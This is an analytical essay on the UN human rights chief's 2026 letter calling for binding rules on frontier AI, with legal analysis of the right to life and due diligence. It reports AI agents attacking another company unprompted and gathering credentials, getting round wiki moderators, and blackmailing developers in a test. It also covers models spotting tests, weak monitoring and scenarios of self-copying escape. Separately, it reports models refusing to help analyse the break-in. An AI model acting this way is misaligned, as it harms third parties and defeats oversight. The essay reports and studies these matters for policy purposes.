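The same result makes later, better scores harder to trust. Anthropic has reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, onwards no longer resort to blackmail in this test. That is real progress if the models would behave the same way outside the test. But newer models are also better at recognising tests, and this one has been public since 2025. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told governments in July 2026 that frontier models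 could deceive humans and understand when they were being tested. So when Türk spoke of AI that "blackmails developers", he was citing an old result. Anthropic believed it had fixed the behaviour, but it was relying on a test that had become less reliable.

### From the incidents to existential risk

The Hugging Face incident is by far the stronger evidence for Türk's fear. The agents attacked another company without being told to, despite controls at two firms. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents achieved more as a group than any of them probably could have alone. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the others. People who worry about losing control of AI have long predicted something like this, reasoning that a system with almost any goal will do better with more resources. OpenAI called the incident a "warning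 shot" and expected many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last such warning.

These incidents are still far from a permanent loss of human control. That would require agents to keep running after people tried to stop them, and these agents depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. The attack on Hugging Face faded on 12 July, when many of the runs ended. On the German wiki, the agents got around the moderators, but their activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI appeared on the site, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had shut them down. The incidents are good evidence that OpenAI could not see what its agents were doing, but much weaker evidence that it could not have stopped them once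 it knew.

That distinction may not hold for long. A more capable agent left unsupervised for a week could copy itself to computers its developer does not control, and switching off the original would then achieve little. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself in this way in any of its first three incidents.

Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI had removed safeguards for the tests that its public products have. When it later repeated the hacking tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but it does less to address the worry about losing control, because developers train and test their most capable models before those protections are in place, and the July agents came from that stage.

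The most relevant outside judgement of catastrophic risk concerned Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's. Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. But it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal website ai.rud.is.

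METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. The reviewers thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

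Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. A favourable finding about Anthropic's models also does not clear the OpenAI model that led the July attack.

METR's reassurance, even if correct, is temporary. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as models improve unless another safeguard replaces it. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Faster research would leave less time to find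 better protection than the models' own limits.

The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and published in February 2026, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a loss-of-control scenario but were improving in relevant areas. In June, the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", either "on its own" or in the hands of people who mean to misuse it, as Johnson reported. "Catastrophic" is weaker than "existential", and "could" doesn't specify a probability, but harm that AI does "on its own" includes the kind of danger Türk described. He praised the panel in his speech but did not cite its warning.

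## The letter of 14 September 2026

On Monday 14 September, Türk sent governments and AI developers the letter he had promised in his speech, and he shared it with the press. Shimbun Akahata's *AI regulation* (2026), a report in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, says the letter was addressed to the world's countries, led by the United States and China, and to the frontier AI companies. Quotations from the letter come from two news stories, the UN News report that Global Issues reprinted and AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Neither story lists the companies that received the letter, and neither prints it in full, so it may contain requests that they don't mention.

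Türk had relied on unnamed "industry insiders" in his speech, but by the time he sent the letter, some insiders had spoken publicly. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Another Anthropic employee, who stayed, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, AFP reported. Türk welcomed the proposal in Amodei's essay, and industry self-regulation in general, but explained why he thought they fell short.

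### The argument

Much of Türk's argument rests on competition between developers. He wrote that "the current race towards ever more powerful AI" was a "step change" in risk, and that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change". In a race, even a cautious company has a reason to hurry, because a rival may release its model first. Governments have often regulated new technologies, such as cars and aircraft, after accidents and improved the rules as they learned. That approach fails if the first serious accident is irreversible, so Türk's claim supports making rules in advance. But the damage from the incidents known by September was mostly repairable, and neither news story quotes him on why later ones might be different.

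He also objected that the world depended almost entirely on "a small number of powerful companies" to choose well for everyone. This argument is calmer than his complaint about a "handful of men", and it is stronger because it doesn't depend on those men being greedy. A well-meaning company can also misjudge a risk, and outsiders may have no way to correct it.

Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, similarly said in November in CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026) that without legal requirements, safeguards "depend largely on each company's policies". The interview's introduction describes 38 lawsuits against OpenAI in a US federal court, including one from the government of British Columbia. They accuse the company of failing to warn police about a ChatGPT user who killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February. If the accusation is right, OpenAI made a decision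 about public safety based on its internal policy.

Türk wrote that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept". A bad decision could harm many people who never bought the product and had no chance to refuse. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking tests. Türk also wrote, "No country can govern this technology alone." A national law binds the developers within that country's reach, but its people are still exposed to models built elsewhere.

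Türk wrote that the "handful of States" that host the leading companies had "a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable if they did not. He did not leave these states the option of waiting until everyone agrees. Giving them this obligation makes practical sense because a regulator in the country where a developer has its offices, staff and bank accounts can demand documents and impose fines, while most other governments can do little more than restrict a product at home.

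Türk wanted the United States and China to "align their approaches", so that rivalry between them would not set off a "race to the bottom". Each government might be content with strict rules on both sides but fear that regulating alone would slow only its own companies, so both hold back from regulating. Alignment removes that fear only if each government can tell whether the other is enforcing its rules, which is difficult when the software runs in a guarded data centre. The two governments could align their approaches by passing similar national laws, without signing a treaty.

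Finally, he appealed to fairness between generations. People "now entering adulthood", he wrote, would inherit the consequences of these decisions "without having a say in them". This is only partly true of young adults, since they can vote in most democracies. It is truer of children, and of people of any age in countries without a frontier AI company, whose governments have little influence over the developers. He asked for openness, attention to young people's rights, and humility from those in charge.

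### What he asked for

UN News lists three measures that Türk wanted host states to introduce. AFP leaves them out and focuses on his appeal to work through multilateral organisations and forums.

| Demand | Addressed to | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report serious incidents | States that host frontier companies | A law, where none exists |
| Verify what AI models can do | States that host frontier companies | A law giving testers access, though companies can also agree to it by contract |
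| Make human rights due diligence compulsory | States that host frontier companies | A law, where none exists |
| Align approaches to frontier AI | China and the United States | An agreement, or similar national laws |
| Work out how to govern frontier AI through multilateral bodies | All states, and companies | An agreement between states, and a decision by companies to take part |

A reporting duty would require a developer to tell a public authority when its system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or escapes the developer's control. This is probably the least burdensome of the three measures, and the events of the summer support it best. Before the attack on Hugging Face, such a duty could have alerted a regulator to the forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May, but only if it covered near misses and events during testing.

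A reporting requirement would not have helped during the week or so it took OpenAI to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits raise the separate question of whether a user's conversation with a chatbot can count as a serious incident. A law would have to settle that, along with how quickly companies must report and to whom. Neither news story reports Türk's view on these points.

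Channel Africa's *UN Rights Chief demands binding controls on frontier AI* reports that Türk asked for "independent verification" and "binding regulation". The story closely follows one by UN News that contains neither "independent" nor "binding". "Independent" is probably faithful to what he meant, since he had asked for independent verification in his speech. To verify what a model can do, an outside tester usually needs access to it before release, with some of its public safeguards removed, and enough time and computing power to find abilities that a quick test would miss.

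It would still matter who did the verification. According to UN News, the host states would be responsible for it. A government is independent of a developer in that the developer does not control it, but it may want the same model for its own army or intelligence services. It might then have reasons not to disclose what it finds.

Capability tests would also have missed much of what went wrong in July. OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking, because it was measuring that skill. But it misjudged how the agents would use the skill and whether its controls would hold. To catch such a failure, an outside tester would also have to examine the model's behaviour and the developer's security, which requires much more access.

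Human rights due diligence is the broadest of the three and the one Türk's office knows best. On 18 June the office published a report on states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system. The report treats due diligence as the "foundational concept", according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. In February Türk had told Sharma that technology companies must follow the UN's principles on business and human rights, which are not themselves law. In September he wanted host states to make that a legal duty.

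Incident reporting and capability testing are more familiar from the AI safety debate, but some human rights organisations want them too. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls for independent third-party verification and mandatory incident disclosure. It lists loss of control among the ways AI could do large-scale harm.

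Türk also wrote that the risks of AI, and the way governments and companies manage them, should be judged mainly by their effect on human rights. On this view, safety includes protecting people, communities, institutions and future generations, as well as ensuring that AI does not destroy humanity. A model could pass every hacking test and still fail because it invades people's privacy. This broad definition gives his office a reason to be involved, but it also makes it harder to set priorities. A regulator with 20 testers might have to choose between checking hiring software for bias and checking whether a model can escape its test environment, and the letter's standard, as reported, would count both as safety work.

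### How the letter differs from the speech

The letter is more specific than the speech in most respects. It singles out China and the United States, whereas the speech referred to "countries hosting AI", and it describes duties that a parliament could write into law. Türk also answers the claim that safety rules slow innovation, which he had not discussed when he addressed the Council.

Red lines, however, were the most prominent request in the speech, and neither news story about the letter mentions them. If Türk left them out of the letter itself, the change is significant, because reporting, verification and due diligence are only ways of supervising companies that build dangerous systems. A developer could report every incident, open its models to testers, publish its due diligence and still be allowed to build such systems.

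In the speech, Türk had promised to urge companies to take steps within their own control, but almost all the specific demands in the letter are for governments. In the reported passages, he asks companies to act urgently and join the multilateral effort, but does not specify what they should do. This fits his view that self-regulation is "nowhere near sufficient", which gives him little reason to ask for more of it.

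### Whether safety rules slow innovation

Türk rejected the industry argument that safety protections slow innovation. Nobody, he wrote, should have to surrender their human rights "in exchange for claims of technological progress". His argument was moral. Even if safety rules cause delay, avoiding it would not justify allowing the harm they prevent. By writing "claims of", he also implied that the promised progress might never arrive. Neither news story quotes any evidence from him on whether safety rules do delay products.

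Türk's principle works well against a company that wants to impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it, but less well when there are rights on both sides. Few people would let a drug maker skip its trials because the medicine might turn out to be good. But Türk also wrote that AI could help to cure diseases and tackle the climate crisis, and life and health were among the rights he thought unchecked AI would threaten. If a safety rule delays a cure by a year, the patients who die in that year lose something that human rights are also meant to protect. A full defence of safety rules has to weigh those losses against the harm the rules prevent, and Türk's principle provides no way to do that.

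One of the industry's best specific arguments is about security. The New York Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reported on an open letter of 27 August in which a group of technology companies wrote that making AI widely available for defence could help fix "weaknesses that have accumulated ...". Rules that restrict a capable model hinder defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face had just had a version of this problem when Anthropic's models refused much of the work of analysing the July break-in. Those refusals came from Anthropic's own policies rather than a law, but a badly drafted law could make them common.

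State intervention has already disrupted access to some AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials found that it had similar capabilities. For customers who had built a business on one of these models, the innovation argument would be a practical concern.

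But these restrictions limited access to particular models, which is not what Türk was asking for. A duty to report incidents would not take any model off the market. Due diligence takes staff time, but staff can do much of it while engineers build the product. Verification could delay a release if the law required a model to pass a test first, though UN News does not report whether Türk wanted that. The innovation argument is therefore weak against incident reporting and stronger against strict verification. Even then, a company that knows the tests in advance can plan for them, which it cannot do when officials step in shortly before a launch.

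Smaller companies have a different complaint. At the Geneva meeting on AI governance in July, participants pointed out that start-ups often depend on large technology companies for models and computing power, and have little money or expertise for due diligence. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants still thought companies of every size should respect human rights, but wanted large companies to share tools and expertise, and governments to pay for technical support. According to UN News, Türk's office had announced a helpdesk on business and human rights in November 2025. The helpdesk could answer some of the smaller companies' questions.

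A law limited to frontier developers would avoid most of this problem, because those companies are few and rich. It might still burden their customers, because a large developer that has to account for how people use its model may pass the questionnaires on to every start-up that builds on it.

Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different countries. UN Secretary-General Guterres accepted part of that complaint at the Global Dialogue in July, saying that "a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs, divides the world" and "protects no one". In the speech, published by the United Nations, he proposed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluation. That is a better reply to the industry than Türk's, because he treats cost as a real problem and offers a way to reduce it. But it depends on agreement between governments, which Türk was still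 asking for two months later.

Many advocates of regulation are enthusiastic about what AI could do. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by former heads of government, Nobel laureates and leading figures in AI, predicts great benefits in health care, education and agriculture, but describes the gap in governance as "becoming a crisis". Its signatories agree with the companies about the benefits but disagree about how much risk to accept in pursuing them.

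By 14 September, several leading companies were not making the simple form of the innovation argument. Amodei had proposed outside evaluation of models and more time for safeguards, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had said they agreed. Türk still disagreed with them, mostly about whether the law should require such measures. A company that accepts outside testing voluntarily can choose the tester, limit the access and stop the testing when a rival pulls ahead. A legal duty would remove those choices, but some developers have a reason to want one because it would also protect careful companies from competitors that take fewer precautions.

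### What followed

Neither the UN News story nor the AFP story included a reply from a company or a government, but both came out on the day of the letter, when it was early to expect one.

On the same day, Donald Trump called the fear that AI could wipe out humanity a hoax and said that regulation would only benefit China. AFP's Japanese service reported the remark alongside the letter but did not present it as an answer to Türk, though it amounts to a rejection of his premise. Trump also used the rivalry that Türk wanted to defuse as a reason not to regulate.

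The day before the letter, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for a broad, consensus-based framework for global AI governance. Speaking at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, he also offered to lead an "open-source zone" for AI among its members. His words were much closer to Türk's, but a framework that needs consensus gives every participant a veto, and the reported remarks did not include incident reporting, verification or due diligence.

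The White House Accord, two weeks later, did not meet Türk's main objection, because it left companies to enforce their own promises.

Neither news story mentions a deadline for replies or a date for Türk to report on them. His second term began on 12 October and runs until October 2030, so he has time to return to the subject.

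## Whether human rights law covers a risk to all humanity

Türk wanted governments and companies to govern frontier AI in a way "grounded in international human rights law", AFP reported. He thought unchecked AI threatened the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security, according to Global Issues. In the passages the press quoted, he did not explain why these rights would cover human extinction. But there is a reasonable legal argument that they do, and lawyers have already worked out much of it for nuclear weapons and climate change.

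### The right to life

The argument starts from Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. Article 6 gives every human being a right to life and requires the law to protect it. The Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts separate from the Human Rights Council, monitors the treaty. The Committee's interpretations carry weight with lawyers and courts but do not bind states.

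The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, from 2018, is its current interpretation of Article 6. It says that governments must refrain from killing people and must also adopt laws to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies. A government may be in breach even if nobody dies. The Committee set no upper limit on the size of a threat, although it mostly had ordinary dangers in mind. Its examples of businesses that need continuous supervision are transport companies, hospitals and security firms. Since the duty covers these smaller dangers, it would be strange if it did not also require a government to protect its people from a company that might kill them all.

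The duty also requires a state to regulate companies on its territory whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people in other countries. On this reading, the American government owes people in Kenya, as well as people in California, some protection from OpenAI's mistakes. That gives a legal basis to Türk's claim that the states hosting frontier AI companies have a particular obligation.

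However, the Committee asks only for reasonable measures that do not place "disproportionate burdens" on the state. A government that supervised its developers properly would not break the treaty just because a disaster happened.

The UN Human Rights Committee has applied the right to life to dangers on this scale before. In 1984 it called the design, testing, manufacture, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life". In 2018 it found that using or threatening to use them is incompatible with respect for that right, as the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy noted in *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons* (2021). States that study or develop any new weapon must also consider its effect on the right to life. This is a precedent for a duty that begins while engineers are still developing a dangerous technology. It is an imperfect precedent for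 AI because frontier models, unlike weapons built to destroy, have many harmless uses and some that save lives.

The 2018 comment also treats climate change as a threat to the right to life of future generations. The Committee was thinking of people who will be born into a damaged world. Extinction would prevent them from being born, and it is much less clear that someone who never exists can lose a right. The legal argument does not depend on future generations, since about eight billion living people already hold the right to life.

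A permanent loss of human control is harder to fit under the right to life in Article 6 if it kills nobody. The nearest right is probably self-determination, the right of peoples to decide their own political future, in Article 1 of the same treaty. Lawyers have used it mainly for colonies and occupied territories, so applying it to software would be a much bigger step than applying the right to life.

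### How far the climate analogy goes

Climate change is the closest analogy because private companies cause much of the danger, the harm crosses borders, and the worst of it lies in the future. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, what states must do about climate change. It was the first legal question the Assembly had referred to the Court by consensus, according to Eye on ESG's *ICJ issues opinion on state obligations in respect of climate change* (2025). The Court answered on 23 July 2025, calling climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions" (quoted in A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*). The opinion isn't binding, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance on the duties states already have.

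The International Court of Justice relied heavily on due diligence, a state's duty to make its best efforts to prevent harm, but not to guarantee success. Those efforts may include laws, a system to enforce them and enough vigilance to make both work. They must extend to private actors, and the Court repeated an earlier tribunal's remark that the duty matters especially where private parties carry out most of the activity. Private parties play an even larger role in frontier AI than in greenhouse gas emissions.

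How much a state must do depends on current scientific knowledge, the risk of harm, the urgency, and the state's capacity to influence events. By that last test, the United States and China would have to do far more about AI than any other country. For climate change, the Court described the required standard as "stringent".

Several lawyers expect the opinion to affect companies too. Subedi argues in *Interlinkages between Human Rights, Climate Action and Due Diligence Obligations of States* that the Court seems to have turned due diligence from a fairly soft principle into "a powerful standard", and expects states to pass their obligations on to businesses. Savaresi and McVey (2025) also see potentially far-reaching consequences for private emitters in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, although the opinion is about states.

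The analogy is weakest on the science. The Court justified its strict standard by citing the UN climate panel's "very high confidence" that risks and losses grow with every increment of warming. AI researchers, by contrast, have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is and can't tell a court how much the next one would add to the risk of extinction.

AI also lacks a counterpart to the Paris Agreement. The Court could limit governments' freedom to set their own climate targets because they had already agreed on a temperature goal, which it took to be 1.5°C. A court could tell governments to be careful with AI, but it would have no agreed goal to judge them by. The red lines Türk requested would help to fill that gap. The Court also relied partly on a long-established duty not to cause significant harm to the environment, which may not cover a rogue AI system.

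Blame is easier to assign for AI than for climate change. So many people and firms emit greenhouse gases that it is hard to blame any one of them for a particular flood, but only a few companies train frontier models, and the attack on Hugging Face came from just one of them.

### The Guiding Principles and what companies owe

Human rights treaties place their duties on states. To fill the gap for companies, the Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights on 16 June 2011. They have three parts:

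1. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses.
2. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which includes carrying out due diligence.
3. People whose rights a company has harmed should have access to an effective remedy, such as compensation.

The word "responsibility" in the second part is deliberate. It refers to what society expects of a company, and ignoring it is illegal only where a national parliament has made it compulsory.

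The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) confirms that states' human rights duties and companies' human rights responsibilities apply at every stage of an AI system's life. But it mainly covers organisations that buy and use "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. It does not directly cover development, so it offers little practical guidance to a company about to train a frontier model.

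Under the Principles, a company that cannot deal with every risk at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irreversible if it waited. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Extinction is the worst possible outcome on all three counts, so a developer that followed the Principles literally would put even a fairly small chance of it near the top of its priorities.

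The third part, though, is useless against extinction, because nobody would be left to claim or pay compensation, so the law could help only by preventing it.

### The June 2026 report on due diligence

The office's June 2026 report deals mostly with the first part of the Principles, which covers the duties of states. The UN Human Rights Council had requested the report in a July 2025 resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, which passed without a vote. The fullest account is García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a commentary on a University of Valladolid website.

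Türk's office argues that states already owe due diligence over AI and need no new legal principle. It traces the duty to two old disputes, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that harmed American farmland and over mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. It also draws on a 2025 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights asked states for "enhanced due diligence" on climate change. That standard includes forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring and access to remedy.

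The office says AI makes the duty harder to carry out because systems are opaque, collect huge amounts of data, can spread one error across a whole population and often have suppliers in several countries. Agents that interact with one another add to the opacity. According to García Salamanca, the office concludes that these features increase a state's responsibility. A government is responsible for risks it knew or should have known about, and it cannot claim ignorance of those already in the scientific literature.

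The office divides the state's task into four:

- **Prevention.** States should assess the effects on human rights throughout a system's life, from design to everyday use. They should also check the AI that they buy from private companies, because many procurement rules lack binding human rights standards.
- **Regulation of business.** States should combine legal duties with incentives. In higher-risk areas, supervisors should be able to investigate companies and order independent audits, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.
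- **Accountability and remedy.** People should be able to contest a decision made with AI and have a human review it. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre adds that the office wants states to stop companies from using excessive claims of trade secrecy to block access to justice.
- **Participation and cooperation.** States should consult the people affected, and work together so that companies cannot escape to a country with weaker rules.

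The most demanding recommendation, on precaution, is that a state may have to forgo or ban a high-risk use if it cannot adequately assess or reduce the risk. García Salamanca reads this as shifting the burden of proof, so that a state must show a system is safe before deploying it, instead of people having to prove harm afterwards. That would be a very strict test for extinction risk, and by METR's account the evidence in Anthropic's risk report would not pass it.

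But the office names policing, borders, migration, welfare and the military as the high-risk areas, and none of the three summaries mentions extinction. The office published the report three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its precautionary advice concerns the decision to deploy a system, but those agents did their damage during testing. Governments would have to apply the same reasoning to training and testing to cover the risk Türk warned about in September.

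García Salamanca mainly criticizes the office for not explaining how anyone would enforce these duties against an unwilling state. The office proposes no compliance mechanism and ends by inviting governments to use its advisory services.

### What due diligence would ask before a training run

A developer might plan to train a model that it expects to be much better than its current one at hacking and working unsupervised. The Guiding Principles and the June recommendations can be applied to this case, although they were not written for it.

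The developer would start its assessment before training, since a model can do harm long before release. Its staff would use smaller models and past trends to estimate what the model might be able to do. They would then list who could suffer if the estimate were wrong, including outsiders whose servers an agent might reach, such as Hugging Face. The Principles also call for consulting the people affected. For a risk to everyone, that can only mean consulting those who speak for the public, such as governments, independent scientists and civil society groups.

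The company would then act on what it found. It might have an outside firm try to break out of the test environment, monitor the agents' reasoning from the first day, and give someone the authority to stop the run. It would also decide in advance which results would require stopping the run, because that decision gets harder once it has spent a few hundred million dollars. If it could not reduce a grave risk enough, it would postpone the training.

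During the run, the developer would keep checking whether the precautions worked. Once an OpenAI team noticed the message board in late May, a serious due diligence process would have led the company to reopen the original assessment before the hacking tests in July. Finally, the developer would publish its reasoning, leaving out details that could help attackers, and give outsiders a way to report harm and claim compensation.

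Frontier companies already do parts of this under their own safety policies. A legal duty would require them to show that work to someone who could object. It would not set an acceptable level of risk, because neither the Principles nor the summaries of the June report give a number.

### Weak points in the legal argument

The hardest question is whether extinction from AI counts as "reasonably foreseeable". After the warnings from industry insiders and the UN's scientific panel, a government can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. But a court may require more than expert concern, because the steps from today's incidents to extinction remain speculative and estimates of the probability differ enormously.

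The Committee's limit on burdens helps with this problem. Requiring a rich company to report incidents and admit testers is a small burden, so even a small chance of disaster could justify it. Halting all frontier training would be a far greater burden and would need much stronger evidence. The right to life therefore supports the modest demands in Türk's letter better than it supports a halt.

Another difficulty is that nobody can yet claim to be a victim. In *E.W. et al. v. the Netherlands*, more than 6,000 people complained to the Human Rights Committee that the planned deployment of nuclear cruise missiles violated their right to life. In 1993 the Committee refused to hear the case because the deployment had not made them victims of an actual or imminent violation. A complaint about a future AI system would probably fail for the same reason. Governments would still have a duty to prevent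 foreseeable deaths, but they could easily neglect it if nobody could take them to court over it.

Article 6 also does not bind companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic directly. It can reach them only through national law, so the argument depends on the governments that host AI companies. The United States and China have accepted different treaties. The United States ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, while China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. China ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 2001, which the United States has signed but not ratified.

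Article 6 is therefore a treaty obligation for the United States but not for China. The best treaty argument against China would use the right to health in the second covenant, which is a less direct fit. Both covenants include self-determination, so each country has accepted it through one of them. Many lawyers also think the right to life binds every state as customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states, but what the right requires is more open to dispute under customary law than under a treaty.

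Even in the United States, the treaty has limited force. The Senate attached a declaration that prevents people from relying directly on the treaty in American courts, and the government has long denied that it protects people outside US territory. That denial matters less for extinction than for most harms, because a danger to all humanity also threatens everyone in the United States. The government would therefore owe the duty to its own residents even on its narrow reading.

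### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Some critics of the AI industry think that discussing existential risk draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, made this argument against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and left out the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few hands.

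Much of the objection's strength comes from the evidence on discrimination and surveillance, which is far better than the evidence on extinction. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men no more than 0.8% of the time. No one can produce comparable figures for the risk of extinction. Türk's September speech also lends the objection some support, because he didn't mention bias.

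Some evidence counts against the claim about attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured public concern, and the result may not hold for parliaments, whose time is more limited.

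A more practical reply is that many measures address both kinds of harm. IHRB worries about discrimination and abusive surveillance as well as loss of control, and it also wants binding rules on risk disclosure before release and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Gebru and her co-authors had themselves called for regulation to force companies to be transparent. An auditor with a legal right to inspect a model could look for racial bias and signs of deception, and a public record of incidents could include both wrongful arrests and escaped agents.

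The reply holds for transparency and outside scrutiny, but it is weaker for more specific measures. The Next Web pointed out that the EU's existing prohibitions concern how people use AI on other people, not what a system can do. A ban on scraping faces from the internet, for example, would not contain an AI agent that hacks computers. Conversely, the moratorium described in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* would apply to frontier AI, so a welfare office could keep using an older program that wrongly cuts off people's benefits.

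Making an AI model safer can conflict with protecting its users' privacy. A developer trying to catch dangerous uses of its model may want to read more of its customers' conversations and keep them for longer. Under the usual test in human rights law, the company or government would have to show that the monitoring was necessary and that it intruded on people's privacy no more than the danger justified.

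## The companies' offer to slow down

Two days before Türk's letter, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies slow down, and leaders of three rival developers agreed with him within nine hours. No law required this offer, so what the companies did next is a test of Türk's claim that self-regulation is "nowhere near sufficient". By early December, Anthropic had taken real but modest steps, and OpenAI was in a public dispute with three safety researchers it had dismissed.

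### Coxon's resignation

The idea of slowing down was already common inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement from July, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei. They warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The statement does not mention extinction. The Decoder noted that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, not a pause, and that they disagree among themselves.

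Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was much blunter. When he resigned on 8 September, the day after Türk's speech, he wrote on X that both companies were behaving irresponsibly. He accused them of rushing to build superintelligent AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views within a day, according to Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. In his best-known line, Coxon said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also called for the companies to coordinate and argued that they should not keep decisions about safety to themselves, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

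Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger was also the employee who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That figure is his personal judgement, and he could not speak for every colleague. But his team does the research meant to prevent that outcome, so his agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

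### What Amodei proposed

Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up AI development (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face had occurred. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, though far short of extinction. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

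"Pacing" in his sense does not mean stopping. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
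2. **Coordination between companies in democratic countries.** They agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

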